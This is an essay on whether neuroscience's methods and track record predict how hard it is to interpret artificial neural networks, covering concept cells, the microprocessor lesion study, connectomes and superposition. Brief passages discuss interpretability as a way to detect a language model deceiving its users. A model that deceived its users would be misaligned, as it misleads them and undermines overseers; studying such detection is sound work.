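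The newest evidence about what these cells do when there is nothing to see comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 of which also responded to its written name. They then made up a short story from the pictures that had triggered responses in each patient, and the patient memorised it. When patients recalled an item, the matching cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the picture reappeared. The same cells became active again together during deep sleep. Work on rats and mice suggested that they might replay the order of the story, but the matching of cells to pictures was reliable enough to show that they did not.

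### Cells that mix several things

In the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals switch between tasks and rules, a typical cell is harder to label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The activity of many cells depended on a combination of the first object, the second object and the type of task. The researchers could still decode each of these from the whole population, even after removing each cell's preference for it from the data.

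*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* distinguishes linear mixing, in which the effects of the variables add up, from nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. The difference affects what a downstream cell can do if it only forms a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold.

Suppose a monkey sees two pictures, each of a face or a house, and should respond only if they are of the same kind. Cell X fires (1) if the first picture is a face and otherwise stays silent (0), and cell Y does the same for the second picture. A downstream cell that compares a weighted sum of X and Y with a threshold cannot solve the task. Whatever the weights, the values for face–face and house–house add up to the same total as the values for face–house and house–face, so the first two cannot both be above the threshold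 while the other two are both below it. Adding a cell that fires in proportion to X + Y does not help, since the downstream cell could already compute that sum.

Now add a messy cell, M, that fires at 12 spikes a second for face–face, 3 for face–house, 5 for house–face and 9 for house–house. The downstream cell can compute 2M − X − 5Y − 5:

| First picture | Second picture | X | Y | M | 2M − X − 5Y − 5 |
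|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face | 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Face | House | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| House | Face | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| House | House | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

Any threshold between 0 and 13 now gives the right answer. M has no obvious name, but almost any irregular set of firing rates would have worked. With enough cells like M, a downstream cell can learn to assign any response to each combination by changing only its weights. Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility as the number of independent dimensions in the population's activity, and found that this number fell when the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixing, although the evidence is only correlational.

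So a brain has good reason to contain cells that are hard to label, but it is less clear how common they are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two regions it covers. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal cortex contained both mixed cells and cells that responded only to a number, only to its place in the sequence or only to the decision. The population's pattern for "same" or "different" was simple, and it carried over to pairs of numbers that the researchers had not used to identify it.

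Mixing therefore makes single cells harder to read, but the population remains readable. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* even lists easy readout among the benefits of mixing, since a simple linear classifier can extract one variable with little interference from the others. Researchers still have to know which variables to look for, and, as with probes of artificial networks, successful decoding does not prove that the brain uses the information the way the decoder does.

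### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Nobody can check a method for reading brains against a known right answer. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik raised a related problem for molecular biology in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists who collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range and record which damaged part goes with which fault. They would have a catalogue of important components but still not know how a radio works.

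Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early games console used a nearly identical chip. Engineers had already photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring so accurately that a simulation of its 3,510 transistors could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours, simulated the first ten seconds of each from start-up, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

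They knew what the methods should find. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers, then fetches the next one. Computer science students learn how transistors make up adders, and how adders and registers produce this cycle.

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first image. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, a little under half, made no visible difference. A neuroscientist who got similar results from brain cells might well conclude that each of the 186 was specialized for one behavior, such as playing Donkey Kong.

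But nothing in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, which is just a program that the chip reads from memory. The transistors carry out small general operations such as addition. Suppose one of them carries a digit from one column of a sum to the next, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong from starting, but we would learn very little about what the transistor does or which other games depend on it. Some of the transistors whose removal has no effect may also be essential a moment after the first image appears.

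Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as Hubel and Wiesel had compared firing with the angle of a bar. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness. None of the five they show directly helps set the brightness, and their apparent tuning probably reflected different stages of the game.

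Studying many parts of the chip together also gave results like those from brains. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet larger groups were strongly coordinated, as are groups of neurons in the retina and cortex. The average activity of each region of the chip had rhythms much like those of brain tissue. In the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation, though some neuroscientists take such rhythms in the brain as clues to how regions communicate.

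Granger causality did somewhat better. This method treats one region as influencing another if its past activity helps to predict the other's future activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and when the chip ran Donkey Kong it reported influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but identifying them falls far short of explaining how the chip computes.

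Jonas and Kording blame the approach and do not think the task is impossible. If they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, the lesions would have pointed to the adder, and if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. A working neuroscientist would also have followed up the odd results, for instance by testing the brightness-tuned transistors in a different game. The experiment shows that the standard analyses reveal little without a hypothesis, even when the data are complete.

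### Is a chip a fair test?

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, praises the experiment but calls the comparison between a chip and a brain something of a straw man. Engineers deliberately isolate a computer's levels from one another. The people who designed the 6502's transistors and the people who wrote its video games did not need to think about each other's work, so there is no reason for a single transistor to correspond to anything on the screen. A brain has no such separation. Its behaviour can only change through gradual changes to its cells and connections, and the essay suggests that this process ties the cells more closely to the animal's surroundings.

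As evidence, the essay cites the greater success of the same kinds of method on brains than on artificial networks. Besides the Aniston cell, its examples include neurosurgeons who evoke vivid experiences with tiny currents, and experimenters who can erase a particular memory in an animal, predict its future path from its brain activity, or trigger mating by stimulating certain cells. The author presents the explanation as a guess, but it accounts for the difference in results.

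Jonas and Kording anticipated part of this. They agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but point out that most of the differences make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of component, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. They also note that a brain cell can seem tuned to something merely because it lies upstream or downstream of the cells that compute it.

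The strength of evidence about what a cell represents depends on how demanding the test is. The transistors matched one variable, brightness, within one game. The Halle Berry cell responded to one person across photographs, a drawing, a costume and a written name, and few accidental correlations would survive so many changes. The chip result is therefore a strong reason to distrust a match with one variable in one setting, but a much weaker reason to distrust a match that holds across such varied stimuli.

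### Complete wiring diagrams

Jonas and Kording could not have simulated the chip without its full wiring diagram. Since 1986, neuroscientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that the connectome did not by itself explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

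One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show what the parts do. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but nobody knows this for most neurons. The properties of each connection, such as its strength, are also hard to measure. Another reason is that function is hard to infer from wiring alone. An algorithm that sorted the transistors in one region of the 6502 by their connections found sensible groups, such as those that hold a value between ticks of the clock, but this fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

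He and colleagues describe the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. A cash register adds prices (the computation), works digit by digit with carrying (the algorithm), and does this with gears or circuits (the implementation). A connectome describes only the implementation. Someone who had never heard of addition could have a perfect diagram of the gears and not know what the machine was for.

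The maps have since become much larger. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections, and recordings of tens of thousands of the mapped cells made while the mouse watched videos. By combining the two, researchers showed that cells with similar responses are more likely to be connected. This is a useful rule for how the cortex is wired, but it falls far short of describing what that piece of cortex computes.

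The best prediction of neural activity from wiring so far has been in the fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network using the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They did not know how the individual cells and connections behave, so they estimated the unknown properties by training the network to detect motion in videos. They did not fit the model to any recordings of fly neurons, yet its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies.

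This goes well beyond what Jonas and Kording thought in 2017 that anyone could do with a connectome. But it required a good guess about the circuit's purpose as well as its wiring, and biologists had formed that guess from decades of experiments on how flies see. Nobody can say as precisely what most of the mouse's cubic millimetre is for. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study something close to this combination of anatomy, an objective and a learning procedure, though here it also produced predictions about particular cells.

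### Brains under the four standards

Neuroscientists can often label a part of the brain by what it responds to. The labels are good in early visual cortex, where experimenters can vary a bar of light in only a few ways and can try them all. In the medial temporal lobe, a cell's label is the picture that drew the strongest response out of about a hundred, and most cells have no label. Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive cells might have turned out to be a concept cell if they had shown the right picture.

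Causal accounts of one behaviour exist mainly for small circuits and simple animals. In *C. elegans*, destroying a single cell of certain types visibly changes what the worm does. The causal role of concept cells is less clear. Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, so the Aniston cell probably helps the patient store and retrieve memories of Jennifer Aniston rather than recognise her on the screen. The recordings during recall fit this, but neither team tested it by switching concept cells on or off.

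Neuroscientists have almost no grounds for ruling out a behaviour. Their recordings cover short sessions and a narrow range of situations, and the brain keeps changing afterwards. Even a complete connectome, usually made from a dead animal, describes the brain at a single moment.

Nobody has a short description of a whole brain, or even of a worm's nervous system, from which one could work out what it does. Lillicrap and Kording's argument predicts this for brains that have learned a great deal about the world, but it is weak evidence for the argument, because the methods of neuroscience can miss a short description that exists. The microprocessor has such a description. Its cycle of fetching, decoding and executing can be described in a paragraph and the circuits that perform it in a textbook, and each of the games is a program of a few kilobytes. Given perfect data, the standard methods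 of neuroscience recovered a clock, a read–write signal and 186 transistors that seemed specific to individual games, but not this description.

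## Does difficulty with brains predict difficulty with artificial networks?

Neuroscientists may have made slow progress because they can measure so little of a living brain, because their methods are poor, or because what a brain has learned has no simple description. People who study artificial networks can measure everything, since they can read every number in the system. Poor methods could still hold them back, as the microprocessor experiment suggests. And if brains are hard to describe because they have learned so much, an artificial network that has learned as much should be equally hard to describe.

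### What complete access is worth

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the practical advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return later to exactly the same units. They can also read the weights, which a connectome leaves out. Different groups can study the same network and build on each other's findings. Olah's colleagues all know, for example, that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars. In contrast, other laboratories can't record from the neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston in one patient's brain.

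Researchers can also calculate gradients, which show how an activation would change if any input or weight changed slightly. Feature visualisation uses gradients to find out what a unit detects. It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect whole heads or just eyes, and researchers would struggle to tell which if they only recorded its responses to photographs. The unit probably detects heads if feature visualisation produces a complete dog's head, and eyes if it produces only an eye.

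Artificial networks are also easy to edit. Olah mentions researchers who removed trees from generated images by ablating units, and others who blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. A third group rewrote a large part of an image classifier from scratch and put their version into the network. This is a small step towards Lillicrap and Kording's standard for real understanding, which is that people should be able to build such a system directly. Researchers can also retrain a network on simpler data and watch a mechanism form, and they can often look up the data a network learned from, while no one has a full record of what an animal has seen.

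Weight sharing, one of the advantages Olah describes, helps less with today's largest models. InceptionV1 uses the same weights at every position in an image, which reduces the number of distinct units in its early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah counts about 1,000 of them, few enough for a small team to look at every one, compared with some 150 million cells in the human primary visual cortex. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but they have far too many distinct units for anyone to examine each by hand.

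### Regions, layout and redundancy

Brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks in some ways. They contain specialised regions, such as one for recognising faces and a network of several for language. Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that language can fail while navigation, reasoning and arithmetic survive. These regions also lie in roughly the same place in everybody, so a discovery about one person's brain helps researchers interpret another's. Artificial networks are less consistent, because training from a new random starting point may put the same function somewhere else or spread it over several layers. This matters little while everyone studies copies of one network, but developers release new models every few months, and findings about one may not carry over to the next.

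Specialisation is a matter of degree in both brains and artificial networks. Recordings from mice show that information about what the animal sees and does is present all over its brain, and some human brain regions serve many functions. In artificial image classifiers, early layers represent edges and textures, and later layers represent more complex features. Language models also seem to process text in stages.

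Brains are also redundant, since they have to survive injuries and the death of cells. This makes it easier to find roughly where a brain does something, because an experimenter with a thick electrode only needs to hit the right area. But it makes it harder to prove by ablation that any particular part is necessary, because other cells can take over from the damaged ones. Self-repair in language models similarly hides the importance of a component.

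### The case for optimism

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), Pope argued that brains have turned out to be surprisingly easy to interpret. Pope asks readers to imagine that an alien gives researchers a collection of AI systems, some as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. The researchers have a few decades to study them with 1960s technology. They cannot copy, pause or rerun the systems, and each system learned from different data that is now lost. They can insert at most ten electrodes into each system, and every electrode is so much larger than the circuits that it can only measure or alter an average over many circuits.

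In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and in 1963 Robert Heath showed similar effects in people. The technique has worked in every vertebrate researchers have tried. Anyone who judged by progress on artificial networks would expect these researchers to have learned almost nothing.

Pope accepts that such results may be less impressive than they look, and that neuroscientists have put in more effort. But Pope suspects that brains are easier to read than artificial networks of the same size. One possible reason is that brain cells have few connections. If a cell must respond to trees but can have only a few inputs, the best input is a single cell that represents trees. Another is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that an artificial network cannot rely on any one of them. If a tenth of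 the units are off at any time, a concept must be represented by three units for the chance of losing it to fall to one in a thousand (0.1³), so dropout spreads concepts across units. Since evolution did not select for legible brains, Pope concludes that capable and legible designs must be easy to find, and that engineers who aim for them should do even better.

In the comments, one reader objected that finding clues about a system, such as a sign that it expects a reward, is different from understanding what it is doing, why and how. Pope replied that the two differ only in degree, because better explanations cover more of the factors behind a behaviour. Another reader noted that the brain's "reward" areas match the ordinary idea of reward only approximately, and that relying on such a match to control a superhuman AI might be disastrous. A third thought that brains are redundant enough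 to tolerate crude electrodes, whereas training pushes artificial networks towards something like the shortest possible program, which is very hard to read. Pope answered that artificial networks must be robust too, because training constantly changes every part of the network, and parts that stopped working whenever their neighbours changed could not learn together.

This last answer seems right to me as a reply to the shortest-program comparison, but Pope's larger argument is out of date. Pope wanted to explain why research on artificial networks had achieved so much less than research on brains, and that gap has since narrowed or closed. Researchers can now make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request by altering its activations along one direction, which is at least as precise as running a current through a rat's brain. But they understand the rest of the model almost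 as poorly as Olds and Milner understood the rest of the rat's brain.

Evolution may also have made brains more legible by accident. He et al. describe the economist Herbert Simon's idea that a system of nearly separate modules can adapt quickly because changing one module does not disrupt the others. Modules may also save energy. If evolution favoured modular brains for these reasons, their legibility is a by-product of pressures that the ordinary training of artificial networks may lack, so it is weaker evidence that legible designs are common.

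### What the Human Brain Project's failure implies

Others have drawn a pessimistic lesson from neuroscience. The Human Brain Project, a European programme estimated to cost about $1.6 billion, set out in 2013 to simulate a human brain. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had threatened to boycott it, and it never produced the simulation. One critic of interpretability research has called the project a cautionary tale for Anthropic, an AI company that tries to understand large models circuit by circuit. On this view, running a complicated system is the quickest way to find out what it will do, and easier access to its internals speeds up interpretation only moderately.

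Several people disagreed, including a former neuroscientist who suspected ordinary mismanagement and inflated goals. Others argued that interpretability researchers don't need such detailed predictions. Nobody can tell which move the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, an overseer may only want to know whether a model is deceiving its users. The critic replied that deception may depend on fine details, and that predictions that hold in the laboratory may fail elsewhere. That worry is fair, but it applies equally to the critic's preferred method, because running a model in the laboratory doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere either.

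I think there is a simpler reason why the project's failure is weak evidence that artificial networks are hard to interpret. The project aimed to build a working copy of a brain inside a computer, whereas people who study an artificial network start with a perfect copy. If it had succeeded, neuroscientists would have had what interpretability researchers have now, a system that they could run, inspect and alter but not yet explain.

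### The same detectors in two kinds of network

Artificial image classifiers learn detectors for edges and curves, and neuroscientists had already found both in animals. This overlap is weak evidence of a deep similarity, because almost anyone designing a visual system would include these detectors. A less obvious detector found in both artificial networks and animals is stronger evidence.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small patch contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side a smooth or coarse pattern (low spatial frequency). Such patches typically occur where a hummingbird's feathers or a microphone's mesh meet a blurred background. Feature visualisation, photographs and artificial test patterns all supported this description.

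The weights also show how the network builds these detectors. Units in the layer below fall into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" has positive weights from the fine group on the left and negative weights from it on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse group. Other detectors use the same arrangement, rotated. Of the twenty units in the next layer most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help to find boundaries. Three other classifiers contained similar families of detectors, all between 29 and 33% of the way through the network, so the layout of artificial networks is not entirely arbitrary.

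Five years later, a study of mice found something similar, though that was not its aim. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked how much an image can change while a cell keeps responding. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained an artificial network to predict each cell's responses. Over 33,714 cells in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correction for noise. For each cell they studied further, they used the network to design twenty images that differed from one another as much as possible but should still produce at least 85% of the cell's strongest response. When they showed such images to the same mice, the cells responded at about 75% of their strongest response.

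Many cells had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a fixed pattern, and the other to any piece of a certain texture. Images that fit this description drew 86% of the response to the original designs, compared with 31% for images with texture across the whole receptive field. In a random sample of 1,200 cells, 76.5% preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues compared these cells to high-low frequency detectors and suggested that both help find object boundaries.

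The match is more convincing because nobody had designed the experiment to find it. But the model that produced the images was an artificial network of the kind used for image classification, so it might favour features typical of such networks. Ding and colleagues reduced this risk by trying a different architecture and by testing the images on living mice. They also found that blanking out the fixed part of a cell's best image lowered the real response to 74%, while blanking out the texture lowered it to 33%. Their most striking result on boundaries has less support because it comes from the model's predictions and not from recordings. The model predicted that, with shapes filled with stripes, 99.1% of cells would prefer an image with a boundary to a uniform one.

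### Alike, but are they legible?

Shared detectors show that different learning processes can arrive at similar solutions. This helps interpretation modestly, because a feature identified in one system suggests what to look for in another, and because networks are then less likely to represent the world in ways entirely foreign to animals. It does not show that either system is easy to understand, since the two could also share features that nobody can name.

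Neuroscientists have known for years that two systems can be similar without being easy to interpret. Networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in the primate visual cortex quite well, but critics complain that using them as models of the brain replaces one black box with another. Researchers are also more likely to notice a shared feature if they can already describe it, so a list of known matches will make both systems look easier to interpret than they are.

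The evidence for legibility comes from the artificial network, where researchers could tell from the weights how a detector was built. Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS map to study wiring in the mouse, and could compare 706 connected pairs of cells. They scored each cell's flexibility by how varied its preferred images were, on a scale where simulated simple cells score 0 and complex cells 1. The receiving cell scored 0.16 higher than the sending cell on average, against 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This supports the old idea that the cortex builds flexible cells from less flexible ones, but it doesn't show how any particular cell is built.

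Marr's levels of analysis help to specify how two systems are alike. He et al. give the example of object recognition, where image classifiers tend to rely on texture and people rely more on shape. One could say that both perform the same computation, recognising objects, with different algorithms, or that the classifier performs a different computation, recognising textures. Either way, the two can share early detectors and still differ in how they tell a cat from a dog.

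The levels also show what a list of circuits leaves out. To explain deception in a language model, He and colleagues would first ask what counts as deception and when the model engages in it. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them to produce an answer. They would also ask which circuits and units carry out these steps. They find that most interpretability research has concentrated on questions of this last kind.

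### Testing the tools where the data are complete

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks because they resemble biological ones. Jonas and Kording had run a similar test on a microprocessor, which is much less like a brain. Lindsay even sees an advantage in not knowing how a trained network works, because scientists who know the right answer in advance may steer a method towards it without noticing, and systems simple enough to have a known answer favour methods that find simple answers.

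When the right answer isn't known, researchers have to judge a method by whether it predicts the results of new experiments. Lindsay ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best: the method gives nothing interpretable, it gives some intuition, it suggests a definite experiment, or it suggests an experiment that then confirms the suggestion. For example, a network might classify handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. Demixed PCA tries to separate the network's activity into patterns that carry the digit and patterns that carry the noise. If the separation works, a researcher can delete the noise patterns and test whether the network recognises digits better. An improvement would be the best outcome in Lindsay's ranking.

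Most artificial networks have no rhythms and no random variation between trials, so they can't be used to test whether studying these features in brains is worthwhile. But one favourite tool of neuroscience, measuring how sharply single units are tuned, has already done badly in artificial networks. In several studies Lindsay cites, sharpness of tuning predicted performance much less well than neuroscientists would expect, and in some cases sharper tuning went with worse performance.

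Lindsay also treats Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism as something researchers can investigate. If thorough testing shows that simple accounts of artificial networks are mostly out of reach, neuroscientists should treat this as evidence about the brain. The inference from artificial networks to brains is stronger than the reverse, because a method that fails on a brain may simply have had too little data. A method that cannot explain a network even when every weight and activation is available will probably not explain a brain, unless the brain's specialised regions make up for the missing data.

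### How much weight the parallel can bear

Neuroscience's track record is a poor guide to whether researchers can label the units of an artificial network or trace one of its behaviours. Both tasks depend on recording the right units and changing them precisely. Neuroscientists are weakest at this and interpretability researchers are strongest, so Potts is right to expect easier progress on these two tasks.

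The parallel with brains is a stronger argument against expecting a short description of a whole network, because complete access to a network does not reduce how much it has learned. Lindsay admits that a satisfying description may not exist, but thinks it is reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. This is a modest expectation, since a description a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights would still fill a gigabyte.

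## Why did researchers conclude that single neurons have no single meaning?

If artificial networks are easier to label than brains, a natural first step is to label their neurons one at a time. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. Between 2018 and 2023, many researchers came to think that most neurons in language models are polysemantic and that looking for the meaning of each one was a mistake. This view shaped the field for years before some researchers challenged it in 2026.

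### Do readable neurons matter more?

The first doubts were about whether readable neurons matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One network read handwritten digits, and the other two sorted photographs from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections. The researchers scored each unit by how strongly it preferred one class of image:

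selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, deleting more selective units tended to do less harm (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

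Networks that generalised better also seemed to rely less on any single unit. As the researchers deleted more and more units, networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned from true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

But average accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than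 half of the units in the same layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and a unit's selectivity predicted this kind of damage well.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed DeepMind's finding about overall accuracy. The two studies are compatible because a cat neuron may matter a great deal for recognising cats even if it has little effect on the network's overall accuracy.

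DeepMind's measurements also don't fully support the conclusion that many readers drew from them. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, bicycles and tractors, so its class selectivity is low even though its meaning is plain. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features, and that their result might not hold for features.

Later experiments did not settle how much selective units matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that deleting single units can give misleading results because other units may do the same job. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), experiments that deleted many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training to make networks more or less selective. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*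 (2023) recounts that more selective networks coped better with images designed to fool them, while less selective ones coped better with natural distortions.

### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, were much more hopeful about neurons. They had spent thousands of hours studying single units, mainly in InceptionV1, and made three claims that they openly called speculative:

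1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best evidence for the first two claims came from a family of units that detect curves. Feature visualisation of these units produced curves, and the photographs that activated them most also contained curves. The units responded to artificial curves at the expected angles, and when the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response faded as its neighbour's grew. The researchers could read a method for detecting curves in the weights leading into the units, and later units used the results to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers used this method to set the weights by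 hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. This evidence is much stronger than a label based on a few striking photographs, though it could not exclude a rare second meaning.

The third claim had less support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Ding and colleagues later found similar cells in mice, which supports the claim only for early vision.

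*Zoom In* also reported neurons that don't fit a single label, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations between those meanings.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to how this mixing arises. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing could not be due to difficulty in telling them apart. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A later layer can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs seldom occur together.

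### Three features in two dimensions

Two years later, a team mostly at Anthropic tested whether ordinary training would produce superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the network a list x of n artificial features. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstruct it:

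h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed activations h. The table WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions, which is how much one feature adds to the reading of another when it is active. For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Training adjusted W and the constants b to reduce the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance:

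L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Suppose there are three equally important features and two dimensions. Only two directions can be at right angles, so one option is to store two features cleanly and drop the third. Another is to place all three at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature now lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value. With b at zero and every active feature at 1, the network computes:

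| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and the output is perfect. When two are active, the output still shows which two, but each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out completely.

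Whether this arrangement is better than dropping the third feature depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network drops the third feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average, p, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The 120-degree arrangement has an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, the expected error is 0.09 for dropping one and only 0.0165 for overlapping all three. If each is active half of the time, the errors are 0.25 and about 0.56. In this simplified case, overlapping gives the smaller error when p is below one third.

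Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in trained networks. They gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. In those networks a negative reading is as much of an error as a positive one, so storing an extra feature always adds at least as much error as it removes.

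As sparsity rises, the least important features go into superposition first, and the most important keep a dimension to themselves for longer. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension. Such a network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. When they varied sparsity and importance, the best solution appeared to jump from one option to another, which they compared to a phase change in physics. Tom McGrath of DeepMind later solved a version of this case exactly and found that some transitions are gradual.

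Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for features. A space with n dimensions has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network cannot necessarily use them all, because small interferences add up when many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the number of features using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For a fixed sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the proportion rises as features get rarer.

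### When neurons take on several features

The compressed activations in this model differ from neurons because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Rotating all the directions together would therefore leave the output unchanged. The residual stream of a transformer is similar in this respect. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which makes training more likely to align features with single units.

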